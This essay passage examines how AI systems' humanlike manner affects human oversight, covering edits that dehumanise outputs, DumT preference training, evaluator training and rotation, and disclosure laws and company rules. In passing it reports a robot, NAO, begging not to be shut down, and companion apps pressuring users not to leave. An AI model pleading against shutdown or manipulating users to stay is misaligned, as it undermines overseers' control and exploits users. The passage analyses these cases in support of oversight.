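Developers can also change the system's language. In *Dehumanizing Machines*, Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) asked 350 people to rewrite AI outputs so that they sounded less human. They combined these edits with proposals from earlier research into an inventory of 28 types of change, including removing "I", expressions of empathy and customer-service phrases, and adding a statement that the system is an AI.

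Few of these changes have much evidence behind them. Of 11 earlier papers that proposed changes to a system's outputs, only five tested whether the changes made it seem less human. Even a positive result on that test would not show that people catch more errors.

Edits meant to make a chatbot seem less human can backfire. One participant changed a chatbot's claim that it was a young teenager from 2008 to 2012 to say it was "a young AI" in those years, which still gives it a humanlike past. A more serious problem for oversight is that participants often deleted expressions of uncertainty because doubt seemed human to them. Even "Confidence: 100%" struck some as humanlike. If a chatbot says "maybe" more often when it is wrong, deleting the word removes a useful warning.

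DumT, the training method that accompanies the HumT measure of humanlike tone, makes the change inside the model. Cheng and colleagues took 500 pairs of answers in which people had preferred the less humanlike one. They then trained Llama 3 on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, a method that needs no separate reward model. It reduces

loss = −ln σ(k × [gain(chosen) − gain(rejected)])

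Here an answer's gain is the increase in its log-probability since training began, and k is a constant the developer sets. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to produce the chosen answer and less likely to produce the rejected one.

The retrained model scored 0.70 on RewardBench, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two answers, compared with 0.65 for the original. Part of the gain was probably unrelated to tone, because a model trained on 500 preference pairs chosen without regard to tone scored 0.67. DumT did worse on the ordinary chat section, where the benchmark tends to favour replies such as "Sure, I can help with that!"

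Instructing the model to sound less human worked poorly. The instructed model only changed "A great choice!" to "Good selection!", while the DumT version went straight to the answer. Nobody has yet shown that people notice more errors in DumT's answers. Its shorter, denser replies might make errors easier to find, or they might sound more authoritative.

Making a learning system plainer by removing every expression of need or doubt can also reduce the useful feedback it gets. People taught a dancing robot more accurately when it reacted appropriately to its scores, and they gave another robot many of the examples it asked for. It makes more sense to remove the cues that carry no information, such as automatic compliments, and to keep those that predict errors or show what the system needs.

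### Training and rotating evaluators

Evaluators may get better at finding errors when they receive feedback on their own mistakes. Halfway through the coding study, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed. They fixed 28 percent of the silent defects before this feedback and 51 percent after it. Every participant received the feedback, so practice with the tasks could explain some of the improvement. Their confidence hardly changed, so they became better at finding defects but not at knowing when they had missed one.

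Experience with AI seems to help less than knowledge of the subject. Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the silent defects and beginners 17 percent, although one group had only seven people and the other six. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. In the health study, people who used language models more often were no better at rejecting false texts in the chatbot format (r = −0.06). A code reviewer may therefore benefit less from a course on how chatbots work than from practice in designing tests that would expose likely mistakes.

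Rotating evaluators is meant to stop them from growing attached to a system or complacent about it. People who left an imaginary cat with a reliable robot checked on it less as the weeks passed, which suggests rotation could help. But its effect on error detection is untested, and a new evaluator lacks the previous one's knowledge of how the system usually fails. Keeping the same evaluator and having a second person review a random sample would preserve that knowledge, but would mean paying two people to review some of the same work.

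### Laws and company rules

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 50 requires that people know when they are interacting with an AI, unless it is obvious. The Act set that duty to start on August 2, 2026.

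California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. Operators must disclose that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. When they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that it is time for a break. The law excludes bots that companies use only for customer service.

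China's internet regulator published draft rules on humanlike AI services in December 2025. The draft requires a clear notice that the user is dealing with an AI and a reminder after two hours of continuous use. It also forbids emotional companion services from obstructing users who want to leave, which would cover some of the appeals companion apps make when users say goodbye.

Disclosing that a system is an AI is unlikely to remove the effects of its manner, because the people who accepted a warm chatbot's wrong answers already knew they were using a chatbot. Article 14 addresses the problem more directly, but supervisors who are aware of a bias may still be unable to resist it. A regulator could ask providers to show how well the people who will supervise the system detect its errors when using the same interface they will use at work.

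Company rules can shape a model's manner more directly. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, allows a business to give Claude another name and personality, but Claude must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Claude should also avoid flattering people or encouraging reliance they wouldn't endorse on reflection. These are training aims, and only tests of the finished model can show how far it meets them. Microsoft's draft code of conduct, from September 2026, would require the company's models to accept being shut down. Begging to stay on, as the robot NAO did, would be hard to reconcile with that rule.
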